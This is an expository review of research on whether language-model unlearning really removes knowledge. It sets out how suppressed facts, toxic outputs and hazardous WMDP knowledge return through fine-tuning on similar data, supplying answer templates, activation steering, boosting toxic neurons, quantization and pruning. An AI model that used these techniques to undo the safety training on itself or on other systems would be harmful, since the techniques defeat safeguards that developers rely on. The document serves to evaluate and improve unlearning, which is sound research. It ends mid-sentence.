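The on-topic set did badly at restoring the missing names, even though it contains them. One of its answers gives Kuwait City as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, yet a model trained on such answers still couldn't name the author born there. The same-form set restored most of the ten names, though it contains none of them. Same-form data also worked better after unlearning with NPO and SCRUB, and it restored suppressed names in the smaller model Phi-1.5.

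Two further experiments used knowledge from pretraining. In the first, Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7b forget Harry Potter trivia, and tested it on ten questions such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?" Fine-tuning on the on-topic text had little effect, even though the text at least partly answered five of the ten questions. Fine-tuning on questions and answers of the same form about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters sometimes brought the scores back to their original level or above it. The scores above the original level suggest that this data also taught the model, which had no chat training, how to answer questions properly, so part of the gain may not reflect recovered knowledge of Harry Potter.

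In the second experiment, Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to suppress scientific articles in Zephyr and wrote test questions about a passage on ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. They then replaced the passage's key words with nonsense, so that "caravans" contained a "basilican motif". Fine-tuning on this nonsense restored the original knowledge almost completely after about 24 updates. Nonsense written in the form of the test questions restored much less. Similarity to the suppressed text therefore seems to matter more than similarity to the questions. However, the altered passage still mentions ACE by name, so the shared subject may have contributed too, and the published test has only five questions.

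### Training against the sentence pattern

To explain these results, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template and a keyword. In "The author's full name is Hina Ameen", the name is the keyword and the rest is the template. They then compared the average loss per token (the negative log-probability) on the two parts:

loss ratio = L(template) / L(keyword)

A ratio of 1 means training suppressed both parts equally, and a higher ratio means it suppressed the template more. The ratio rose steadily during ordinary unlearning.

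A likely reason is that all the answers share much of the template, so the updates that suppress it add up, whereas each name belongs to a single author. The same thing happened to shared words in He and Glass's dialogue models. A model that can no longer start an answer with "The author's full name is" will seldom produce the name, so the fact would seem forgotten in a test based only on whether the name appears.

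Yoon and colleagues checked this by starting the answer for the model. They asked for the name of the author born in Kuwait City and supplied the answer's template, up to the word "is". The unlearned model then gave the suppressed names about 90 percent of the time, without any fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the loss ratio because it shows that restoring the template is enough to bring back the names.

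Fine-tuning on other authors' names has much the same effect. It makes the template likely again, and the suppressed name then follows. Yoon and colleagues also found that the gradients for the same-form questions were much closer in direction to those for the target questions than the gradients for the on-topic set were, as the overlap formula would predict.

A company that offers fine-tuning could screen customers' data for the names of people whose details its model is meant to forget. Screening for sentence patterns would be much harder. A customer who trains a model on ordinary staff records, for instance, might unintentionally restore someone else's suppressed details.

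### Rewording the forget set first

If a shared template causes the problem, varying the questions before unlearning should help. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the target questions in many forms, a method they call syntactic diversification. One question became a statement that someone born in Kuwait City would later become a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" The researchers discarded rewordings that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The average similarity between the forget-set questions and the same-form fine-tuning data fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

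With the reworded forget set, the loss ratio settled near 1, so the model became unlikely to produce the names themselves. Supplying the template recovered 30 percent of the names after 25 steps of gradient ascent and none later. After 50 steps, the same-form data no longer restored any names. Rewordings from the much smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

With the reworded forget set, the model also needed fewer steps to forget, which limited the damage to the rest of its knowledge. Its average across three scores on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, up from 0.16 with the original set. But it still gave correct answers about those authors an average probability of only 0.06 (up from 0.004). It had lost most of its knowledge of them, and a model this badly damaged may be slow to recover anything.

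The fine-tuning data in this test also kept the original form. Someone who trained the model on questions in the new forms might have more success, though many different forms would make that harder.

### Refusals return the answer faster

Yoon and colleagues also compared penalties with refusals. They trained some models with penalties, using gradient ascent or NPO, and others to answer "I don't know" or, with DPO, to prefer such a refusal to the real answer. The models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner, but when fine-tuned on the same-form data, they recovered nearly all the names within a few updates. The models trained with penalties recovered some names, but consistently fewer.

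This is evidence that penalties can last longer than refusals, at least for facts. However, the fine-tuning data consisted of full-name questions with real answers, so it directly trained the models not to say "I don't know" to such questions. Other harmless data might have left more of the refusals in place.

Training only a small adapter restored suppressed names faster than training all the parameters. In chat models, however, adapters had damaged refusals less than full fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for the adapter than for full fine-tuning, so larger updates may explain the difference.

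### Whether fine-tuning teaches the answer again

A suppressed fact that reappears after fine-tuning may have come from the new data rather than survived in the model. The data could contain the answer, or enough hints for the model to work it out. Yoon and colleagues could rule this out for the TOFU names because they had a reference model retrained without the ten authors. They fine-tuned it on the same two sets of data, and it produced none of the names at any point, even after 47 updates.

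Hu and colleagues ran a similar control in an experiment with TOFU book titles. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten authors, then fine-tuned it on the part of the forget set that mentions just one book by each. The model then named other books by up to 40 percent of the authors, including Al-Kuwaiti's *Le Petit Sultan*. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors named none of their other books after the same fine-tuning. With more updates, the unlearned model began to imitate the titles in the fine-tuning data, and the share of authors whose other books it named fell to 20 percent.

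For real facts from pretraining, there is usually no such reference. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that doesn't need one. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the model's parameters and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

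where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the parameters after complete removal should look no different, apart from chance variation in training.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place.
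2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Fine-tune it on four fifths of the facts, the set T.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, the set V.

Training a model on the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980 gives it no information about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If the model then gets the second date right, that date must still have been stored in its parameters. The fine-tuning data comes from the forget set, so this is a deliberate attempt to undo whatever stops the model from stating facts of this kind, rather than benign fine-tuning.

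They mainly used Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three of their datasets cover knowledge from pretraining, namely the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP after removing near-duplicates. They suppressed the facts as plain sentences, using GradDiff, RMU or training on false answers, and did the fine-tuning and testing with multiple-choice questions. The result is a recovery rate:

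recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

For all three methods and all three datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model did no better than guessing on the material it was meant to keep, training on T still restored much of its accuracy on the dates.

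The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70 percent and the unlearned one 61.6 percent, the recovery rate is 88 percent. But guessing alone gives 25 percent, so the unlearned model has regained 36.6 of the original 45 points above chance, or 81 percent. The correction is modest here but becomes important when recovery is low.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect facts known to be in a model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Suppression reduced accuracy on them to 35 percent, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83 percent. A negative result is less informative, because if each fact were stored in a different place, training on some of them might not recover the rest.

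An experiment that didn't involve suppression also suggests that a model can regain a lost fact without seeing it again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model trained on invented biographies and then on new facts alone. Recall of some old facts collapsed, then recovered with continued training on the same new facts, which can't have supplied the old ones. Recall later declined slowly.

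Such knowledge may not last forever. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small networks were trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on a version without some of its rules. At three levels of the grammar, networks returned to the full version after less fine-tuning relearned the missing rules much faster than untrained networks learned them. After very long fine-tuning, they lost that advantage. Most unlearning runs are short, so they probably end long before this point.

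### Facts that did not come back

Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset gave a different result. It consists of random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning. The birthdays also returned after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent after either GradDiff or training on false answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35 percent recovery rate means about 35 percent accuracy. That is close to no recovery, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2 percent accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

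Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. They tested only one such dataset, and the result depended on its details. The suppressed birthdays did come back in an earlier version, in which a few names appeared twice with different birthdays.

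Yet the names of TOFU authors returned after gradient ascent, although the model had learned them by fine-tuning too. The wording of the forget sets may explain the difference. Deeb and Roger suppressed each birthday in several wordings, such as "In 1965, Aidan Li was born" and "Aidan Li's birth took place in 1965", so later training had less of a shared template to restore. But they varied the wording of the pretraining facts in the same way, and those facts returned almost completely. Rewording the forget set may therefore work only for facts that a model has learned recently and from a small amount of text.

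### What a recovered score measures

Feng and colleagues argue that many relearning tests are inconclusive, partly because practice on multiple-choice questions can raise a model's score even on facts it has never seen. This objection doesn't apply to the recovered names or the Harry Potter passage, because the models had to write those out in full. It applies more to Deeb and Roger's tests on MMLU and WMDP, where training on hundreds of questions could teach a model to spot cues to the right option. It applies less to their tests on dates, since a choice between 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 offers few such cues, and the recovery rate was high there too.

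The format of the data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues used NPO to suppress multiple-choice questions about biology in one model and RMU to suppress scientific articles in another. Each model generally needed fewer examples to recover when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the suppressed data. This fits the finding about sentence patterns, and it means that a tester who doesn't know how a developer trained the model may underestimate recovery. The scoring method also affects measured recovery. After fine-tuning, both models chose the right answer letter about as often as the original model did, but accuracy recovered less when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO.

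They propose that a relearning test add as little information to the model as possible, and that researchers state how much it could have added. They also want tests to cover the ways people will use the model, including open questions. Hu and colleagues' results with RMU show why open questions matter. Fine-tuning raised Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP from 31 to 48 percent, close to its original 52 percent. But when the model had to write its own answers, its score rose only from 1.89 to 2.24 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.92 originally, and most answers repeated a single token.

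A small study of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the RMU version on school mathematics problems raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28 to 70 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original model. The study also examined the explanations that two models gave after an intervention that changed their activations but not their parameters. Of the answers this corrected, only 40 percent in one model and 47 percent in the other came with reasoning that supported them. The rest contradicted themselves or gave no relevant reason. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

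Among questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 percent of the explanations were sound, so much of the bad reasoning came from damage the unlearning had already done. The earlier percentages therefore don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false, but they do show that a multiple-choice score can return almost to its old level in a model that can't use the knowledge properly.

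When fine-tuning repairs general damage to a model, it can also look as if a suppressed fact has returned. In the same study, the GradDiff version gained 28 points on biology after the mathematics training, but it also gained 30 points on MMLU, where it had scored at chance level. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent lowered the conversation score from 5.48 to 1.46, and fine-tuning on harmless science restored both that score, to 5.51, and the hazardous answers. The version with the KL term is better evidence that specific knowledge returned, because it had kept a conversation score of 4.93. Fine-tuning still raised its score on hazardous questions from 2.61 to 3.93, slightly above the original 3.69.

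Damage to a model can also stop a test from detecting knowledge the model still has. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that two Llama-3.1-8B models treated with RMU or a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points on WMDP after modest fine-tuning. The paper warns that a model that regains little may simply have collapsed.

Even the size of the gain can mislead. Suppose one method lowers accuracy to 30 percent and another to 50 percent, and both models reach 60 percent after fine-tuning. The first model gains three times as much, but both end up with the same usable knowledge. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's test, starts from nearly equal accuracy and compares methods by their accuracy on held-out facts after fine-tuning.

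### When the retrained reference recovers too

The retrained reference model in the TOFU experiment gained nothing from fine-tuning, which made the comparison simple. TOFU's facts are about fictional authors, and one can't deduce an author's name from a date of birth. Real facts are often easier to infer. Someone who has never read a person's address might work out where they live from where they vote, work and send their children to school.

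Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, measured whether deleted facts return in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a person, the relation "born in" and a city. The embedding gives each person, place and relation a list of numbers and uses these to rank possible facts by plausibility. The researchers deleted 10 percent of the facts with existing unlearning methods and also trained a reference model from scratch without those facts. They then continued training every model on other true facts, as a company would when its graph grows.

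The deleted facts rose in the rankings of the unlearned models, but they also rose in the reference's, because it could infer some of them from the rest of the graph. Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the difference as a failure to forget. Let F be a score for how highly a model ranks the deleted facts:

leakage = (F of the unlearned model after − before) − (F of the reference after − before)

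If the unlearned model's score rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while the reference's rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the leakage is 0.06, and the other 0.04 is legitimate inference. On one standard graph, GraphDPO, a recent method, had a leakage of 0.044. That was 76 percent of the gap between the original model and the reference, which measures the knowledge the method was supposed to erase. This is a bad case, because Fazel and colleagues report the peak of the most harmful of 48 training configurations.

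They traced the leakage to parameters that deleted and remaining facts share. To make the model forget where someone was born, an unlearning method changes the parameters that represent that person, which also makes other true facts about the person seem less plausible to the model. Later training restores those facts by moving the parameters back, which also restores the deleted fact. Language models share parameters among facts far more widely, so a similar process seems likely in them, but these experiments don't test it.

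In image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that unlearned models regained less than the reference on handwritten digits but more on faces.

In tests on real people and real science, we don't know how often a language model that had never learned the suppressed facts would produce them after the same fine-tuning. A model made to forget a novelist's birth year might produce it again after fine-tuning on her biography because it had kept the year, or because it worked the year out from her age at her first publication. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by choosing facts that don't predict one another, but that excludes much of what developers would want to remove, including skills such as writing malware. Verbatim passages give the clearest evidence that a model kept what it was made to forget, because it can't infer a whole sentence of a novel from a description of a character.

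## Is the suppressed content still inside the model?

Fine-tuning can revive suppressed content, but it also changes the model, and a fact that doesn't return may still be there. Researchers have therefore also looked inside suppressed models without training them further. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the information from the model's activations, or compare the model's parameters before and after suppression. They can also steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs, and see whether the old answers come back.

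A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may never use it. Unchanged parameters show that the parts that produced an output are still in place, but perhaps nothing activates them any more. Successful steering is usually the best evidence that content remains, because the model itself produces the answer, provided the added vector doesn't already contain it.

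### What a probe measures

The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. If h is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant, a probe for whether an answer is correct computes

P(correct | h) = σ(w · h + b)

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers pair a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, record the activations at the last token of each answer, and fit a separate probe to every layer. They use one set of questions to choose the best layer, then report that layer's average probe score for the correct answers to a second set. Half of the training examples are correct, so a probe that has learned nothing will give scores near 0.5, and only higher scores suggest that the knowledge is still in the model.

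A probe can read information that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose moving the model's final internal state in some direction v raises every token's score by 2. The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. A probe could easily find a fact encoded along v, even though that fact would not affect the output.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, express this as two bounds. Let S be the answer, C the text so far and Z the next token. Let ε measure how unevenly a unit step along v changes the scores. Each answer has an average position μ along v, with random noise of variance τ² around it. Then

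I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

Here I is mutual information, and N(μ) measures how widely the positions are spread (for a bell-shaped distribution, it equals the variance). If the variance of μ is 1, ε is 0.1 and τ² is 0.01, the output contains at most 0.01 units of information about the answer, while the internal state contains at least 2.3 units, about enough to identify one of ten equally likely answers.

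The theorem proves that a model can hide information in this way, but not that NPO or any other method produces such a model. The second bound also doesn't hold the question fixed. Each question has only one right answer, so a state that identifies only the question already carries information about the answer in this sense, and even a model that never learned the fact could satisfy the bound.

### Why a probe needs a retrained reference

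Training can also give a probe information that the model lacks. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied this problem in image classifiers, which can be retrained many times with little compute. They made the classifiers unlearn one class of images and compared them with ten models retrained without that class. A linear probe recognized the class with 98.2 percent accuracy in the original model and 45.1 percent in a retrained one. Presumably the retrained model had learned to detect shapes and textures from the other classes, and the probe used these to identify the missing class. Without retrained models for comparison, a tester who found 45 percent accuracy in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for leftover knowledge.

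They also measured how similar the models' internal states were on images of the forgotten class, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same structure. Retrained models averaged 0.800 with one another. The unlearning methods SCRUB and Amnesiac both reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the resulting models' similarity to the retrained models was only 0.517 for SCRUB and 0.087 for Amnesiac, both lower than the original model's 0.580.

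Low similarity shows that a model differs from what retraining would have produced, but the difference could be damage instead of leftover knowledge. If a model falls within the range of the retrained ones, Yong and colleagues conclude only that their test found no sign of incomplete forgetting.

Another precaution is to keep the suppressed content out of the probe's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, which studies small networks trained on an artificial grammar, fits a probe only on sequences that follow the retained rules, then tests it on the deleted rules. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the others. The paper's subtitle contrasts fast suppression of behavior with slow drift in these representations.

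### Probing unlearned language models

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested language models with a more powerful probe, which writes whole answers instead of choosing between labels. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output layer to produce the forget-set answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80 percent of the forget set and tested on the rest.

On TOFU, almost all the unlearned models revealed more through the probes than in their answers. The probes also recovered news articles and hazardous biology that the models no longer produced. When asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a Llama-2 model treated with NPO answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005.

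The results depended on the type of probe. RMU's developers had earlier tested their model with linear probes on multiple-choice questions, and the probes recovered little. But the probe that writes full answers recovered more hazardous biology from the RMU model than from models treated with NPO or SimNPO. Activations may therefore still contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

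However, the outputs in this study often still contained much of the suppressed content. The TOFU model's score for correct answers was 26.7 before unlearning and still between 15.6 and 22.4 after the standard methods. On questions about the news, the score fell from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4. Outputs and activations differ most clearly for verbatim news text, where NPO and two methods designed to make unlearning more robust reduced the output score from 56.3 to almost zero.

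Reisizadeh and colleagues also didn't run their probes on a model retrained without the forget set, so we can't tell how much the probes would recover from such a model. Unless the researchers kept all the questions about each TOFU author on the same side of the train-test split, the probe had already trained on other answers about the people it was tested on. The test on news facts used only 20 held-out questions, so a single answer moves the score by up to five points. The results make it likely that suppressed content remains in the activations, but they don't establish how much.

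### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

For toxic text, researchers have been able to study the parameters themselves. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, before and after DPO training against toxicity. If x is the internal state that enters a layer, kᵢ the pattern that activates a neuron and vᵢ the vector that the neuron adds, the layer's neurons together add

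f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

where f is large when the state matches the pattern and close to zero otherwise.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that told toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94 percent accuracy. They then found the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most closely in the direction the probe had learned. Some of these vectors promote curse words, and one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". To check that the vectors mattered, they subtracted one of them from the model's final state. The average toxicity of its responses to 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

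DPO lowered the toxicity further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Their cosine similarity with the original vectors was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and the same was true of the rest of the model's parameters. The toxic neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset, which moved the model's state away from the patterns that activate these neurons. In this account, DPO teaches the model to bypass its toxic neurons and leaves them intact.

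The offset comes mostly from inactive neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If training shifts such a neuron's vector in one direction, the negative activation moves the model's state slightly the other way. Lee and colleagues found that most vectors in the earlier layers had shifted against the direction of the offset, as this explanation requires. Spreading the change over so many neurons lets the model keep most of its other behavior.

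The researchers then made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. This clearly shows that the toxic vectors still worked. It is better evidence than the similarity of the parameters before and after DPO, because changes that small had already cut toxicity by more than half. But activating the vectors more strongly could make a model toxic whether or not DPO had reduced toxicity by activating them less, so the experiment doesn't settle how DPO reduces toxicity.

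### Small shifts across the whole network

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. In the pre-DPO versions of four models, they set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quieting toxic neurons is the main mechanism, changing those neurons alone should remove most of the toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With 256 toxic neurons changed | With four groups of neurons changed | After DPO |
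|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only about 3 percent in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small changes in activation across the whole network. After DPO, just over half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and most of the others contributed more, so the overall reduction was modest.

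Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation is positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors point toward toxicity and raised those of neurons whose vectors point away. Changing all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. This result partly follows from how the groups were chosen, because they contain about half of all neurons and leave out the ones that DPO had pushed toward toxicity.

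Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, without any training. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia passages slightly less well. They infer that DPO only thinly masks a model's ability to produce toxic text, and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring it back.

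The revision changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but still supports the view that DPO leaves the model able to produce toxic text. In all four models, the vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99. In the multilingual model mGPT, turning down 36 toxic neurons shared across languages removed most of the toxicity, but this kind of intervention can be much stronger than the change DPO makes to the same neurons. The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, many neurons promoted toxicity along one and opposed it along another, so they no longer fit into the four groups.

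*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that earlier preference training leaves knowledge of the rejected text in the model's internal features.

### Facts taught and forgotten in five languages

The corresponding question for facts is whether forgetting changes the part of the model that recalls an answer or the part that puts it into words. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang and colleagues tested this by translating TOFU's questions from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, made it forget two of the 200 authors in one language, and then asked about those two in all five. They used DPO for the forgetting, with an answer such as "I'm not sure" as the preferred response. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and it agreed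 with human judges 89 percent of the time.

The table shows how many points the score changed when the question was in the language the model had learned the facts in. Each figure is an average over five choices of authors.

| Language in which the model learned the facts | Score before | Forgetting in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
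| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Forgetting worked well when the model was trained to forget in the language it had learned the facts in, and much less well in any other language. Forgetting in English had the largest effect on facts learned in German, which shares its script and language family, and in Turkish, which shares only its script. Xiang and colleagues conclude that both script and family matter. They also argue that forgetting transfers better from languages with more pretraining data, namely English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but not for Chinese, which had less effect than German on facts learned in English, Russian or Turkish.

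Forgetting transferred more widely in Gemma-2-9B. In a single run, forgetting in English lowered the scores for facts learned in Chinese by 42 points, in Russian by 60, in German by 79 and in Turkish by 83. In Qwen, learning the facts in several languages also helped forgetting transfer. When the model had learned them in all five languages, forgetting in only English, Chinese and Russian lowered the German score by 84 points and the Turkish score by 75.

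The Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet making it forget them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The English questions must have reached something that the model also used in Turkish. To test this, Xiang and colleagues asked questions in one language and told the model to answer in the language it had learned the facts in. The score rose by 33 points for English questions about facts learned in Turkish, and by 61 for German questions about facts learned in English. The model had often found the fact but couldn't express it in the language of the question.

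Language pairs with larger gains of this kind also tended to transfer forgetting better. The correlation was 0.50, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

### Which layers the forgetting changes

Xiang and colleagues then compared the model's internal states for the same question in two languages, layer by layer. Before forgetting, the states were similar in the early and middle layers and diverged in the last ones, where the model prepares its output in a particular language. After forgetting, the states in the early and middle layers were almost as similar as before, and the main differences appeared in the late layers.

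They found a similar pattern when they compared a question's states before and after forgetting in a single language. The states stayed very similar through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then separated sharply. The change in those early layers was somewhat larger for Chinese. This suggests that forgetting mostly affects how the model turns a recalled fact into an answer.

Similarity between internal states is weak evidence that the fact survives, though. Even unrelated questions produced highly similar states in these models, and a fact could depend on a small part of the state that barely affects the overall similarity score. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that alignment doesn't prove the model is retrieving a fact.

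They also plotted the states in two dimensions and found that forgetting didn't return the states to their positions from before the model learned any TOFU facts. They take this as a sign that the knowledge remains. But a model retrained on the other 198 authors would also differ from one that had learned about none of them. The right comparison would have been with that retrained model, which the study doesn't include.

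### Steering the answers back

The steering experiment gives stronger evidence. Xiang and colleagues estimated the direction in which forgetting shifts the model's activations. They used only English questions about other authors, so the direction couldn't supply the two authors' missing facts. Steering the unlearned models against this shift restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90 percent in Gemma. A random vector of the same size had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

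The direction also restored answers in the other four languages, although it was estimated only from English questions. In Qwen, a direction estimated from Chinese questions worked too. So forgetting seems to involve a shift that the languages share, even though forgetting in one language often doesn't spread to the others.

DPO had trained these models to say they didn't know, so steering might have done little more than stop them from refusing. But answers also returned in Gemma after unlearning methods that don't train models to refuse. The best recovery scores in the five languages ranged from 42 to 81 percent after gradient ascent and from 51 to 69 percent after NPO. Many of TOFU's answers are hard to guess, so much of the suppressed information must have survived.

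The percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength by checking it against the forgotten facts, which someone who didn't know those facts couldn't do. They also needed the model from before the forgetting to estimate the direction, and outsiders usually wouldn't have it. The forget set was only 40 questions about two authors, and the models had recently learned the answers through fine-tuning. The results might differ for facts learned in pretraining or for a much larger forget set.

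### Rounding and pruning the parameters

Suppressed answers can also return when someone compresses a model so that it needs less memory and computation. Quantization rounds the parameters to fewer possible values, such as the 16 that four bits can represent. Pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero. Neither process adds information about the forget set.

Compression can undo forgetting because forgetting often changes each parameter only slightly. Suppose training moves a parameter from 0.0312 to 0.0315, and rounding allows only multiples of 0.01. Both values become 0.03, so the change disappears. The larger values that store the original fact may survive the same rounding.

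In a 2024 experiment on Llama-2-7B, rounding the weights to four bits restored a substantial part of the suppressed knowledge. A small course project later repeated this on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added pruning. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer on the forget set, which was 0.992 before forgetting and 0.104 in a retrained reference model.

| Method | After forgetting | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
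|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Eight-bit rounding made almost no difference. After four-bit rounding, residual access (measured with the reference's level as zero) was 64 percent for GradDiff, 61 percent for RMU and 12 percent for SimNPO. After pruning 30 percent of the parameters, residual access was about 94 percent for all three.

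SimNPO changed the parameters about twice as much as GradDiff and more than three times as much as RMU, which may be why it withstood rounding better. The effect of pruning is harder to explain. The largest changes made by GradDiff and SimNPO fell disproportionately on the smallest parameters, which pruning removes first, but SimNPO held up better at 20 percent pruning. RMU's largest changes were much less concentrated there, but its suppressed answers returned almost as fully as GradDiff's at that level.

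The project used one model and reports a single figure for each setting, with no measure of chance variation. Its write-up also gives the wrong number of fictional authors in TOFU, so the exact figures need confirmation. Still, if the model had lost the facts about these invented people, deleting some of its parameters would be unlikely to bring the probability of the right answers back above 0.9.

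Pruning also repaired some of the general damage from GradDiff. Removing 20 percent of the parameters raised the model's score on other material from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the reference's 0.648. A developer who checked for forgetting only before compression could see the model improve on ordinary tests and miss that nearly all the suppressed answers had returned.

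## Can training make the suppression last?

Suppressed content can return after fine-tuning, pruning or even rounding a model's parameters, often because unlearning changed them so little. Several teams have tried to build methods that last longer. The best way to check these methods is to compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, but that is too expensive for most language models. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) therefore used image classifiers small enough to retrain.

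### Forgotten pictures of airplanes

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Their main forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A network can correctly classify an ordinary picture of an airplane it has never seen, so only unusual ones can show whether it has forgotten anything. A reference network retrained without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly.

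Methods such as SCRUB and Circuit Breaker lowered accuracy on these pictures to about 50 percent, close to the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks for ten more passes on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent, while the reference did not change. The retain set contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the networks must have kept what they had learned from them.

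Recovery was somewhat weaker when new pictures of the same kind replaced the retain set. Compressing the model by rounding its parameters, which can bring back suppressed facts in language models, did not restore the forgotten pictures at all. A method that survives compression may therefore still fail after fine-tuning.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the unlearned networks had not moved far enough from the original. If θ_P stands for the original parameters (also called weights) and θ_U for the parameters after unlearning, the distance between them is

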